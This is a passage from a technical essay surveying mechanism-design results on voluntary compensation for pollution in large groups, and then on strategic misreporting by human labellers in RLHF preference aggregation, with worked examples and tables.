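The same reasoning gives an exact limit for a town of any size. Let $q(v)$ be the probability that the firm builds when a resident claims a loss of $v$, and let $U(v)$ be what an honest resident with that loss expects to gain, after subtracting the loss from the compensation. A resident whose loss is slightly below $v$ could claim $v$ and would be better off than a resident with loss $v$ by the difference whenever the firm builds. Honesty therefore requires $U$ to fall at the rate $q(v)$ as the loss rises. A resident with a loss of 1 must expect at least 0, so

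$$U(v) \ge \int_v^1 q(s)\,ds.$$

The firm has to pay $U(v)$ plus the expected loss $v\,q(v)$. If losses have distribution function $F$ and density $f$, averaging over $v$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{compensation}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(v+\frac{F(v)}{f(v)}\right) q(v)\right].$$

The expression in the large brackets is the resident's virtual loss. It exceeds the true loss because, if the firm pays more to residents with loss $v$, it must also pay more to everyone with a smaller loss, who could otherwise claim a loss of $v$. For uniform losses, $F(v)/f(v)=v$, so the virtual loss is $2v$ and averages 1.

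The plant can therefore pay for itself only if the residents' average loss, across the cases in which the firm builds, is at most 0.375. The procedure under which the firm builds most often sets a cut-off for the average claim that just meets this condition. In a large town the average loss is nearly always close to 0.5, so the firm hardly ever builds. A profit-maximising firm uses a lower cut-off and builds only if the average claim itself is below 0.375.

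| Number of residents | Probability that the plant is efficient | Highest possible probability of building | Probability that a profit-maximising firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 38% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% | 28% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.002% | 0.0006% |

When there is only one resident, the firm can achieve efficiency by offering the plant's whole value as compensation and letting the resident decide whether to accept, but with a hundred residents, no procedure produces an agreement in more than about one in 60,000 towns.

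Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everyone knows that agreement is efficient, yet the probability of agreement still goes to zero. This could not happen with the losses assumed here, because any combination of losses between 0 and 1 is possible. Everyone could be certain that agreement is efficient only if the plant were worth at least 1 per resident, and the firm could then pay everyone 1.

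### Why negligible influence helps markets and prevents agreement

In a large market, a trader who cannot move prices has no reason to lie, because it faces the same prices whatever it reports. A resident of a large town has just as little influence on whether the firm builds, but receives more compensation by claiming a larger loss. The only reason not to exaggerate is the risk of stopping the project, and a resident with so little influence doesn't face that risk.

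The firm could offer every resident the same sum, much as a market sets one price, so that nobody would have a reason to lie about their loss. A trader who dislikes a market price can stay out while the others trade, but a single resident's refusal stops the plant, so the sum has to satisfy the resident with the largest loss. In a large town, a uniform payment would still make honesty easy to obtain, but the firm cannot afford one that everyone accepts. Van Damme and Lang find a similar uniform payment with one buyer and one seller. If the buyer's budget is large enough compared with the seller's, any efficient rule that both accept must always lead to trade at a constant price.

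The incentive to misreport reverses if the firm has the right to pollute and the residents must pay it to stop. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains that residents then understate their losses to reduce their contributions. An honest resident pays more, while the risk that one low report will make the collection fail shrinks as the town grows. If losses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a resident with loss $v$ has a virtual willingness to pay of $2v-1$, which averages 0 across residents. A large town can therefore raise almost nothing per head, even to stop a plant that does far more harm than good. In a large enough town, the plant runs if the firm holds the right and doesn't if the residents hold it, regardless of which outcome is efficient.

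These results assume that everyone knows the distribution of losses. Kambhampati drops this assumption for a firm that supplies a public good and charges for it. Each person places either a high or a low value on the good. The firm's procedure must make honesty optimal whatever the others report, and it must leave nobody worse off. The firm compares procedures by their worst profits, then by their next worst, much as the maximin rule compares the parties' gains. If nearly everyone values the good highly, no single report affects whether the firm supplies it, so the firm cannot charge anyone more than the low value.

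The firm can charge more only by making supply depend on individual reports, which it does by often withholding a good worth supplying. Suppose 100 people each value the good at 1 or 0, and it costs 0.5 per person. If 90 value it at 1, supplying it would produce a surplus of 40, but by Kambhampati's bound the firm supplies it with a probability of at most 0.1 percent. The inefficiency therefore doesn't depend on a particular distribution of values, though this calculation applies to a firm that is profit-seeking and extremely cautious.

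### The status quo or coercion

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the impossibility to general utility functions and to changes of any degree. They consider rules that treat the parties anonymously and whose decisions converge as the group grows. If honesty is an equilibrium under such a rule, the outcome converges to one that doesn't depend on what any party reports. So when some kinds of people gain from a change and others lose, either the outcome approaches the status quo or the rule forces the change on at least some of the losers.

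Lehrer and Neeman illustrate this with American oil fields, where the owners of separate wells can produce more efficiently by running the field as one operation. Libecap and Wiggins reported that in 1975, more than a century after the discovery of oil in the United States, as many as 60 percent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were not completely unified, although there was general agreement that unification was efficient. These figures fit the theory, but owners may also have failed to agree for other reasons, such as sincere disagreement about how much oil lay under each property.

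If the town can overrule vetoes, it can build the plant and pay each resident 0.75, which uses exactly the available revenue and requires no reports. A quarter of the residents then end up worse off, by at most 0.25 each. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the losses consist of, which the calculation doesn't include.

Neeman looks for a milder form of coercion by dividing the right between the firm and the residents. The firm may operate at up to a fraction $y$ of full capacity without anyone's permission, and the residents may prevent it from going further. A resident may then either pay for less pollution or receive money for more, so overstating or understating the harm can leave the resident worse off. In one of his examples, with fifteen residents, fully voluntary, efficient bargaining is possible if $y$ is between 0.531 and 0.538. With slightly more curved utilities, no value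 of $y$ makes this possible. Neeman argues that efficient divisions of rights are robust because they form a range and so survive small changes in preferences, but in this example the range is less than one percentage point wide.

When no division of rights makes voluntary bargaining efficient, Neeman measures how much worse off an arbitrator must make the parties than their rights would leave them. He assumes a firm of known profitability, identical linear utility functions and independent losses that can be as low as zero. With suitably chosen rights, the total coercion required falls exponentially with the number of residents. This result depends mostly on the choice of rights, so it is not really an escape from the impossibility. In the plant example with ten residents, his formula gives the firm the right to run at about 99.99 percent of capacity. The residents give up very little in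 the bargaining because those rights already leave them almost no power to refuse.

### Consent before anyone knows their loss

The parties can avoid the conflict between consent and efficiency by agreeing on a procedure before they learn their own losses. At that point, each resident expects to lose 0.5, so a promise of 0.75 in compensation is attractive to all of them. The agreement has to bind them later, because a quarter of them will regret it when they find that they lose more than 0.75.

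Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies this kind of early consent when a common shock affects everyone's preferences. An arbitrator in a large town hardly needs reports when losses are independent, because the average loss is predictable. But a common shock, such as new evidence that a pollutant is more harmful than people thought, makes the average uncertain, so the reports matter. Hellwig constructs payments that make honesty an equilibrium, always lead to the efficient decision and balance the budget. All participants would accept the procedure before learning their preferences, but the budget would no longer balance if each could still refuse afterwards.

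These payments depend on what participants believe about the shock. Hellwig proves that no anonymous procedure for more than two people can always be efficient and balance the budget while keeping honesty optimal under every such belief. But the imbalance can be small in a large group, and it disappears in the limiting case of infinitely many participants, each negligible. They can then share the cost equally, and nobody gains by lying. Hellwig warns that groups might still gain by lying together, as they can under averaging.

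Early consent may not lead to an efficient outcome if one side has little money. *Pollution claim settlements reconsidered* (Goldlücke and Schmitz, 2018) models a firm and a single town that sign a contract before the town learns how much pollution will hurt it. If the town can pay the firm only a limited amount, the best contract still leads to too little production when the harm turns out to be low.

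An outside subsidy can also close the gap without overriding anyone's veto. The firm would need an average subsidy of 0.27 in a town of two and 25 in a town of 100 to build the plant whenever it is efficient. In *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) study how large a subsidy a designer must have ready in the worst case. They require honesty to be optimal whatever the others report, but let parties decide whether to take part when they know only their own preferences. For one buyer and one seller whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the standard mechanism can need a subsidy as large as 1, while theirs never needs more than 1/4. The average subsidy is the same under both. They also show that efficient trade is sometimes possible without a deficit if the parties commit to taking part before learning their preferences.

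### Losses that move together

Independence is a strong assumption for pollution, because new scientific findings tend to change many people's concerns at once. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that correlated losses can make voluntary agreement efficient in large towns. In his simplest model, each resident loses 1 with probability $s$ and 0 otherwise, where $s$ is an unobserved state common to all residents. Compensation can't be negative, so residents never have to pay the firm.

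The cheapest way to compensate residents who report a loss is to pay them only if everyone reports one. A resident with no loss takes this as evidence that losses are rare, and therefore thinks it very unlikely that all the others have one. The payment is worth much less to this resident than to someone with a real loss. If every value of $s$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the virtual loss of a resident with a loss of 1 is

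$$1+\frac1n.$$

It would be 2 if losses were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For 100 residents, correlation reduces it to 1.01, which a plant worth 0.75 per resident can easily cover.

With 100 residents and an efficient decision, each resident must receive about 28.5 if everyone reports a loss. The firm then owes about 2,850 in total, although the plant is worth only 75 and the firm doesn't build it. If only some residents report a loss, those residents receive nothing, even if the firm builds. They consent only because the rare large payment makes up for this on average. If all the residents agreed to report losses, they could each collect about 28.5 whether or not the plant would actually harm them.

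Pesendorfer recognises that the budget swings are undesirable. He also considers a mediator who must cover all compensation from the plant's revenue every time, and finds that the plant still has a positive probability of going ahead in large towns. Without his restriction to non-negative payments, correlation would allow efficiency even in small groups, but the required payments would grow without limit as the correlation weakened. Hellwig describes related payment schemes as highly sensitive to participants' exact beliefs about one another.

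Correlation between neighbours alone doesn't help. In Lehrer and Neeman's model, people may know a great deal about those close to them, but they learn almost nothing about the group's average from their own preferences. An anonymous rule can use only the group's overall reports, so it cannot check a person's claim against their neighbours' reports. The two results are compatible because Pesendorfer's common state shifts the average for the entire town, and Lehrer and Neeman's assumptions rule out such a state unless everyone already knows it.

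### Excluding people who don't pay

Large groups do pay voluntarily for many shared goods, such as cable television and swimming pools, where the supplier can keep out people who haven't paid. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) shows that exclusion changes the result. A person who understates the good's value still has almost no effect on whether the supplier provides it, but may lose access to it.

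In a large group, a fixed fee does almost as well as the best possible procedure. The supplier announces the fee, provides the good if the fees cover the cost, and admits everyone willing to pay. Each person then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Suppose people's values for the good are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the good costs 0.2 per person in the population. Without exclusion, a large group cannot fund it, even though the average value is 0.5. With a fee of about 0.28, the 72 percent willing to pay cover the whole cost. The other 28 percent are excluded, although admitting them would add no cost. The group still obtains 87 percent of the largest possible surplus. But a fee can raise at most 0.25 per person, so it cannot fund a good that costs 0.3.

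Exclusion works less well for harms. A pool can turn away someone who refuses to pay, but a firm usually cannot keep its plant's smoke away from a resident who refuses compensation. If it can, it can deal with each resident separately and no longer needs everyone's consent.

### Projects that are cheap for the group

The impossibility also depends on how the cost of the public good changes as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite let it grow in proportion to the number of people. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) cites an earlier result by Hellwig that if the cost stays fixed, the probability that the best voluntary procedure provides the good approaches 1 as the group grows. Each person's share of the cost becomes so small that they will pay it even for a slight influence on the decision.

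Xi and Xie find that agreement can be nearly efficient if the total cost grows more slowly than roughly the square root of the number of people. Their procedure needs only a few statistics about the distribution of values, and nobody gains by lying or ends up worse off for taking part. It covers the cost on average, but not necessarily every time.

The square root comes from chance variation in the group's total value. For uniform values, the virtual values average zero, but with 10,000 people their sum has a standard deviation of about 58. A procedure that refuses to provide the good when the sum is far below zero collects a small positive amount on average. Even if the good costs 17 and is worth about 5,000 to the group, the best voluntary procedure provides it with a probability of about 84 percent. In a town of 10,000, the corresponding plant would have to be worth 0.998 per resident,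 almost the maximum loss. The approximation result is therefore useful for very cheap projects, but not for a plant worth 0.75 per resident.

### When payments are impossible

Many agreements do not allow payments, and the parties can only accept or reject what is on offer. Suppose the firm can't pay the residents but would supply each with free heating worth 0.75. Each resident has a one-in-four chance of losing more than that from the pollution, and would then veto the plant. The probability that nobody vetoes it is $0.75^n$, which is 56 percent for two residents, 6 percent for ten and practically zero for a hundred. With payments, the best procedure reached 63 percent for two residents and 21 percent for ten.

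The impossibility for large groups also holds without compensation, because a rule without payments is a special case of the rules that Lehrer and Neeman consider. But residents no longer have a reason to misreport. In a yes-or-no vote without compensation, those who would gain from the plant do best by consenting, and those who would lose do best by objecting. Agreement fails because residents who would lose veto the plant honestly, so checking their claims would not help.

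If the parties can adjust the outcome, concessions can replace payments, and a party can again gain from a false claim. Under the Nash rule, for example, a party could obtain a concession by claiming a high disagreement utility. Concessions on a common outcome can also reduce the others' utilities much more than payments do. In a town of 100, the others could raise 0.5 for one resident by paying about 0.005 each. In the AI example, lowering the frequency $p$ by 0.5 to satisfy one objector reduces every supporter's utility by 0.5.

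The impossibility doesn't apply if every option leaves all parties at least as well off as they would be without an agreement. In the AI example, no party has a real reason to refuse any $p$ between 0 and 1, so an arbitrator who knows this can choose any $p$ without compensating anyone.

Subsidies and Pesendorfer's lotteries are unavailable without money, but residents can still consent before they learn their losses. At that point each expects to gain 0.25 from a plant that provides free heating, so they would all agree to give up their vetoes. A resident who already knows that their loss is close to 1 would refuse to give up their veto.

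## Reporting preferences over the behaviour of AI systems

When a developer trains one language model for all its users, the model's behaviour is a common outcome. If each user instead gets a model that follows only that user's preferences, a report affects only the person who makes it, so nobody has a reason to lie. Users can again gain by lying if they compete for something scarce, such as computing time, which is a divided resource. Personal models also don't settle disputes about what other people do with theirs, so someone who objects to AI-written propaganda gains little from a model that refuses to write it.

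Developers can collect preferences about an AI system's behaviour in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses like the ones they prefer. A developer can also hold surveys or organised deliberations, or let parties write constraints into a safety specification, which lists things the system must never do.

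What a party can claim about its disagreement utility depends on the form of the report. Most research on comparisons assumes that a labeller with reward $r$ prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

Adding a constant to all of a labeller's rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons between responses cannot show how much the labeller would mind having no agreement. The developer therefore has to supply a baseline, such as the current model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses a random choice between the two responses as its baseline. Labellers can still exaggerate their losses when the baseline is fixed, as parties could under the Nash rule. In a survey, people can say they would rather have no system at all. A stated constraint has a similar effect. In the AI example, a rule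 that the system may grant at most half of the contested requests excludes the same outcomes as a claimed disagreement utility of 0.5.

The incentive to misreport arises when labellers are asked for their own preferences and care about the result. Labellers who are asked to apply someone else's preferences are not parties to the bargain. OpenAI wanted the labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, to apply its researchers' preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it chose them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75 percent of the time.

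### Labellers who want to change the model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers of this kind. Each response has a list of numerical features, and a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of them. Each of $n$ labellers (the paper's $k$) compares a fixed set of $m$ pairs of responses. A labeller lies by choosing false weights and answering as if they were its own. Its utility is the true reward it gets from the trained model, and the developer wants to maximise the labellers' average reward.

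In one of the paper's examples, response $a$ scores 1/2 on each of two features, and response $b$ scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both are honest, $a$ has the larger total reward, and the first labeller gets 1/2. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, $b$ appears to have the larger total, and they get 3/4. This lie succeeds under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a training method that maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. If the second labeller instead cares equally about both features, the same lie raises the first labeller's reward from 1/2 to 3/4 under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the smallest reward.

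The paper's examples have only two labellers. To see what happens in larger groups, suppose that half the labellers care only about the first feature and half only about the second. Suppose also that one labeller in the first group tells the same lie, and that the model can mix the two responses. The table also includes the Nash rule with disagreement utilities of 0, because *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* lists a training method based on Nash bargaining. An honest labeller in the first group gets 0.50 under all three rules.

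| Number of labellers | Liar's reward, total reward | Liar's reward, Nash | Liar's reward, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Under maximin, the lie works equally well in a group of any size. When the developer maximises total reward, the liar must exaggerate more as the group grows. With 100 labellers, it must claim to dislike the second feature more than 25 times as much as it likes the first.

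### Overstating a feature nobody cares about

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeller ruins the result for everyone else. In it, 100 labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.01 each, and one cares only about formal tone, with a weight of 1. Response $a$ scores 0.990 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Response $b$ scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on formal tone and 0.995 on the use of bullet points, which nobody cares about. No labeller may report a weight vector of length greater than 1.

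If everyone is honest, the total reward is 0.99 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. The last labeller can claim to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. The reported total for $b$ is then 0.995, just above the total for $a$, so the model gives response $b$. The liar's true reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. With more extreme feature scores, a single liar can eliminate almost all the total reward.

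The construction works for any number of labellers, but only because each of the others cares less as the group grows. Their weights always add up to the maximum that one labeller may report. If the 100 labellers had weights of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the total for $a$ would be 1.98, and no single labeller could change the result with a permitted report. So the example doesn't show that the method stays equally vulnerable to misreporting when the added labellers care as much as the existing ones.

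### The cost of exact strategy-proofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, when $n$ people report their preferences, any training method that never rewards lying may achieve as little as $1/n$ of the best possible total reward. The proof treats training as an election in which the possible responses are the candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only such methods that don't randomise are dictatorships and rules that can choose at most two of the responses. A dictator may slightly prefer a response worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else over one worth almost 1 to them and 1 to each of the others. The chosen response then has a total reward of 1, when almost $n$ was possible. A rule limited to two responses does badly when both are worth almost nothing to everyone.

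The paper's example for methods that randomise has $n$ labellers, who each have a different favourite worth 1 and share a second choice worth almost 1. A random dictatorship always selects one labeller's favourite, for a total utility of about 1, although the shared second choice would give a total of nearly $n$.

This second case requires at least as many possible responses as labellers. A method that ignores the labels and picks one of ten responses at random is strategy-proof, and if rewards can't be negative, it achieves at least a tenth of the best total on average, even with a thousand labellers. The guarantee for randomised methods can therefore approach zero only if the number of possible responses grows along with the number of labellers.

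### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the $1/n$ limit by accepting approximate strategy-proofness and assuming that the model can vary each feature separately. Their method is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. For each labeller, the developer estimates the weights that best explain that labeller's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, the developer draws a confidence set, which very probably contains the weights the labeller used.
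3. The developer picks one set of weights from each confidence set and takes the median for every feature. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a set of medians.
4. The developer rates each possible policy for the model by the lowest reward that any of these medians would give it.
5. The model adopts the policy with the highest rating.

Suppose first that the developer knows the reported weights exactly and can set every feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The best policy sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. A labeller whose true weight on a feature is positive can change the median's sign only by reporting a negative weight, which can only hurt that labeller. Reporting honestly is therefore optimal whatever the others report, as it was for the median on a line.

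A labeller with weak preferences can gain by exaggerating when the number of comparisons is limited. Suppose that the other labellers have strong views and are evenly split on a feature, and that one more labeller gives it a weight of 0.05. If that labeller compares 100 pairs that differ by one unit in the feature, the estimate of its weight has a standard error of about 0.2. The developer usually can't tell whether the weight is positive, so a cautious developer leaves the feature at 0. If the labeller instead answers as if its weight were 1, the developer sets the feature to 1 and the labeller gains 0.05. With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.006 and honest answers lead to the same result.

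With probability at least $1-\delta$, no labeller gains more from lying than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(n/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features and $m$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. The coverage term $\kappa_i$ is large if labeller $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some policy the model could adopt. It has to account for every possible policy because a lie could lead to any of them.

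The bound on the gain shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons, but the logarithm makes it rise slightly as more labellers join. The bound applies to the ex post gain, so it has to cover the case in which the other labellers are evenly split. Such splits are rare in a large group of independent labellers, so the interim gain should fall as the group grows, although the paper doesn't calculate it.

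### How the error depends on the number of labellers

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how far the average reward can fall short of the best possible. The limit has two parts, which are proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(n/\delta)}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(n/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The part on the left comes from using the median instead of the average, and it falls as labellers join. The part on the right comes from estimating the weights, and it grows with $n$ unless each labeller provides more comparisons. To keep the right part constant when the number of labellers doubles, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each labeller.

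A developer with a fixed budget faces a trade-off. The table shows this for a single feature, with a million comparisons divided equally among the labellers. All constants and coverage terms are set to 1 and logarithms are omitted, so only the relative sizes within each column are meaningful.

| Labellers | Comparisons each | Limit on the gain from lying | Error from the median | Error from estimation |
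|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 31,250 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.03 | 32 |

The last column probably overstates the problem. The proof adds up all the labellers' estimation errors, but when there is only one feature, a median can't move further than the largest single error.

The fourth column may be too optimistic, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group. That is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. In the earlier case, nine tenths of the parties gain $p$ from the contested requests and the rest lose $20p$ each. The median weight is positive, so the method grants every request, although this lowers the average reward. More labellers and more comparisons would only make the developer more certain of the wrong choice.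 The paper's claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore needs a condition on how preferences are distributed.

### When features cannot vary separately

The assumption that the model can vary each feature separately (in the paper's terms, that the achievable averages of the features form a hyperrectangle) is doubtful for many features people care about. A longer answer is harder to keep simple, and a model can't both refuse a request and fulfil it. Suppose the features in the earlier example are the probabilities of refusing, warning and granting the request outright. These must add up to 1, so the achievable combinations form a triangle. Three labellers value the responses as follows.

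| | Refuse | Warn | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Labeller 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Labeller 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Even if the developer knows the reported values exactly, the method is no longer strategy-proof. When all labellers report honestly, the system gives a warning. If labeller 1 instead claims that the warning is worth 0, the warning's median value falls to 0.5, the system grants requests outright, and labeller 1 gets a utility of 1 instead of 0.6. With 333 labellers of each kind, a single liar can't change the response, but 167 labellers like labeller 1 can change it by telling the same lie.

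*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids the assumption by holding a separate vote on each query users will ask the model. Every query has two candidate responses, and an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely. A labeller's total reward is the sum of the rewards from each query, so the labeller does best by voting honestly on every one. The model doesn't need to vary features separately, but the developer has to know which queries users will ask, and the result doesn't cover queries with three possible responses.

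Random dictatorship is one such voting rule. It picks a labeller at random for each query and follows that person's choice. The paper proves that a single model can match, to any desired accuracy, the average reward that random dictatorship gives each labeller. In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose almost all possible welfare, because it often follows a majority with weak preferences over a minority with strong ones. The loss was limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

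The same paper also maximises total reward subject to a minimum for each person. Among 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, most of the loss in total reward from these minimums came from a few people whose minimum was hard to meet. The calculation gives these people extra weight, so if the developer relied on people's reports, others would have a reason to imitate them, much as they do under maximin.

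### Standard training and averages

Under certain assumptions, standard training resembles a random dictatorship. The developer pools all the comparisons and fits one model to them, ignoring who made them. If labellers compare responses to the same kinds of queries that users later ask, the fitted model gives everyone the same average reward as a model that answers each query by drawing a random labeller and then a random answer from that person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* concludes that pooled training is strategy-proof if labellers always pick the response they prefer.

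But the usual model of honest labelling assumes that people with weak preferences sometimes pick the response they like less. They gain by labelling as if their preferences were stronger. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labellers slightly prefer response $A$ and pick it 60 percent of the time, while 400 strongly prefer $B$ and pick it 99 percent of the time. A model trained on honest labels gives $A$ in 36 percent of cases. One of the 600 can raise this by 0.04 percentage points by always picking $A$. If everyone always picks their preferred response, $A$'s share rises to 60 percent, and the labels no longer show that the supporters of $B$ care more.

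The incentives change if the developer then trains the model to give only the highest-scoring response. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding that standard methods in effect use the Borda count, which scores each response by how often it beats the others. With three or more responses, a labeller can then help their favourite by ranking a strong rival last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that labellers can act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers, and suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging.

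*The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis of averaging to positions with many dimensions and parties with different weights. If all parties have different favourite points, then in every equilibrium without randomised reports, at most one party reports a point in the interior of the permitted range, however many parties there are. The others exaggerate as far as the range allows. If one party does report an interior point, the outcome is that party's favourite.

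Wu and colleagues also simulated training with two labellers, whose true positions were −0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each labelled 10,000 pairs, and with honest labels the trained position was 0.103. The labellers then took turns adjusting their reports. After three rounds they were reporting −1 and 1, and the trained position was 0.024. The labeller at −0.1 benefited because it had more room to exaggerate. Neither needed to know the other's true position, since each could respond to the other's latest labels. The simulation involved no human participants, and its results for two labellers are only weak evidence about large groups.

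### Payments and weights

Another approach is to make labellers pay for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several proposals extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each party pays the amount by which its report reduces everyone else's reported total. In the bullet-point example, the liar would pay 0.99 to gain 0.1, and so would lose by lying. Hao and Duan (2026) report in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that Sun and colleagues designed such payments for developers who combine several reward models, and that others have proposed auctions for language-model advertising. Hao and Duan object that billing for each query is costly and that most of these schemes collect preferences only once. Payments also favour people for whom money matters less, which is harder to accept when setting a model's values than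 when choosing its advertisements.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use weights instead of payments. A labeller states the probability $\hat P$ that one response is better than another, and the developer averages these statements using the labellers' weights. After customers have used the model, the developer learns which response was better, codes this as $p=1$ or $p=0$, and updates the labeller's weight:

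$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1-\alpha\,\overline{(\hat P-p)^2}\right),$$

where the bar denotes an average over the queries in round $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. A labeller that wants a large weight does best to state the probability it believes, because this minimises the expected squared error. Over time the developer does almost as well as if it had followed the most accurate labeller from the start. Hao and Duan tested the method on randomly generated preferences.

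The method gives labellers a reason to predict customers' experience honestly, not to report their own values. Suppose a labeller dislikes a kind of response that 80 percent of customers prefer. If the labeller states 0.2 to express that dislike, the expected squared error is 0.52, compared with 0.16 for stating 0.8. With 100 labellers, 100 rounds and the recommended value of $\alpha$, the labeller's weight falls to about 0.04 percent of that of a labeller who predicts the majority. A person with minority values therefore has to hide them or lose almost all influence. The 2026 paper applies the method to traffic and radio-spectrum reports, which platforms can later check against sensors or transmission records. According to the paper, ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check.

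Whether a rule encourages honesty also depends on what labellers want. In the 2024 paper, even the median does not encourage it, because each labeller wants its own report to be selected, whatever the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that labellers care about what the model does, which seems closer to what motivates someone with a stake in its behaviour.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check the quality of unpaid users' answers. The developer shows users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who prefer the stronger model's responses. This could help filter out careless answers, but users with unusual values may look as unreliable as careless ones.

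### Blocs and the effective number of parties

In results about large groups, the number of parties means the number of independent decision-makers, and labellers who follow a common plan act more like a single party. Suppose that 10,000 labellers vote on two responses and that those outside any bloc are equally likely to choose either. A single labeller decides the vote 0.8 percent of the time. A bloc of 100 that always votes together decides it about 68 percent of the time, although it has only 1 percent of the votes. If the 10,000 labellers belong to ten equal blocs, they have the incentives of ten parties.

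A bloc that can decide the vote has no reason to lie when there are two possible responses, but it does when there are three. In the earlier table, for example, a sixth of the labellers could replace the warning with unrestricted granting by lying. Blocs can also trade votes, which lets them gain from lying where individuals can't. Suppose the model can vary two features separately, from −1 to 1, and three equal blocs give them these weights.

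| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Bloc 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Bloc 3 | −3 | −3 |

With honest reports, both medians are negative, so the model sets both features to −1. Blocs 1 and 2 then get rewards of −2 each, and bloc 3 gets 6. If blocs 1 and 2 both claim to like both features, the model sets both features to 1, and the rewards become 2, 2 and −6. Neither bloc 1 nor bloc 2 could gain by lying alone. The median is exactly strategy-proof for individuals here, but that doesn't prevent this trade, however large the group is.

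If the developer counts accounts, a bloc can also increase its influence by opening more of them. Under a random dictatorship, doubling a bloc's accounts roughly doubles the number of queries it decides, as long as the bloc remains small. Extra accounts also add weight under the Nash rule and in averages, but not under maximin. Counting each bloc once removes this benefit, but it gives a person in a large bloc less say than a person in a small one.

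Strategy-proofness in the large assumes independent reports with full support. That assumption may hold for a random sample of users who answer privately and don't know one another. It is less realistic for labellers recruited by one contractor, or for people who respond to the same campaign. Participants in a campaign can also agree on a report that nobody would make honestly, and under maximin that report can be effective because no one else makes it. When governments or companies negotiate over a system's behaviour, there may be only a few parties, often with well-known positions, so the ex post gain is the relevant measure.

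### What is known about real labellers

None of these AI papers measures how often real people misreport their preferences about a model's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues present only theory. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses real people's choices but assumes they are honest. The nearest evidence comes from studies cited by Hao and Duan, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claimed the experience or equipment they needed for better-paid work. Those workers lied about facts to earn money, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who want to influence a model's values.

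Such lies would be hard to measure because researchers would need to know the labellers' true preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels express no real preference. Inconsistent labels may then be guesses rather than lies, and labellers who exaggerate may still be consistent. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by telling some labellers, chosen at random, that the developer will average their answers and telling the rest that it will take the median. If the first group gave more extreme ratings, the difference would show strategic reporting even though nobody's true preference was known.
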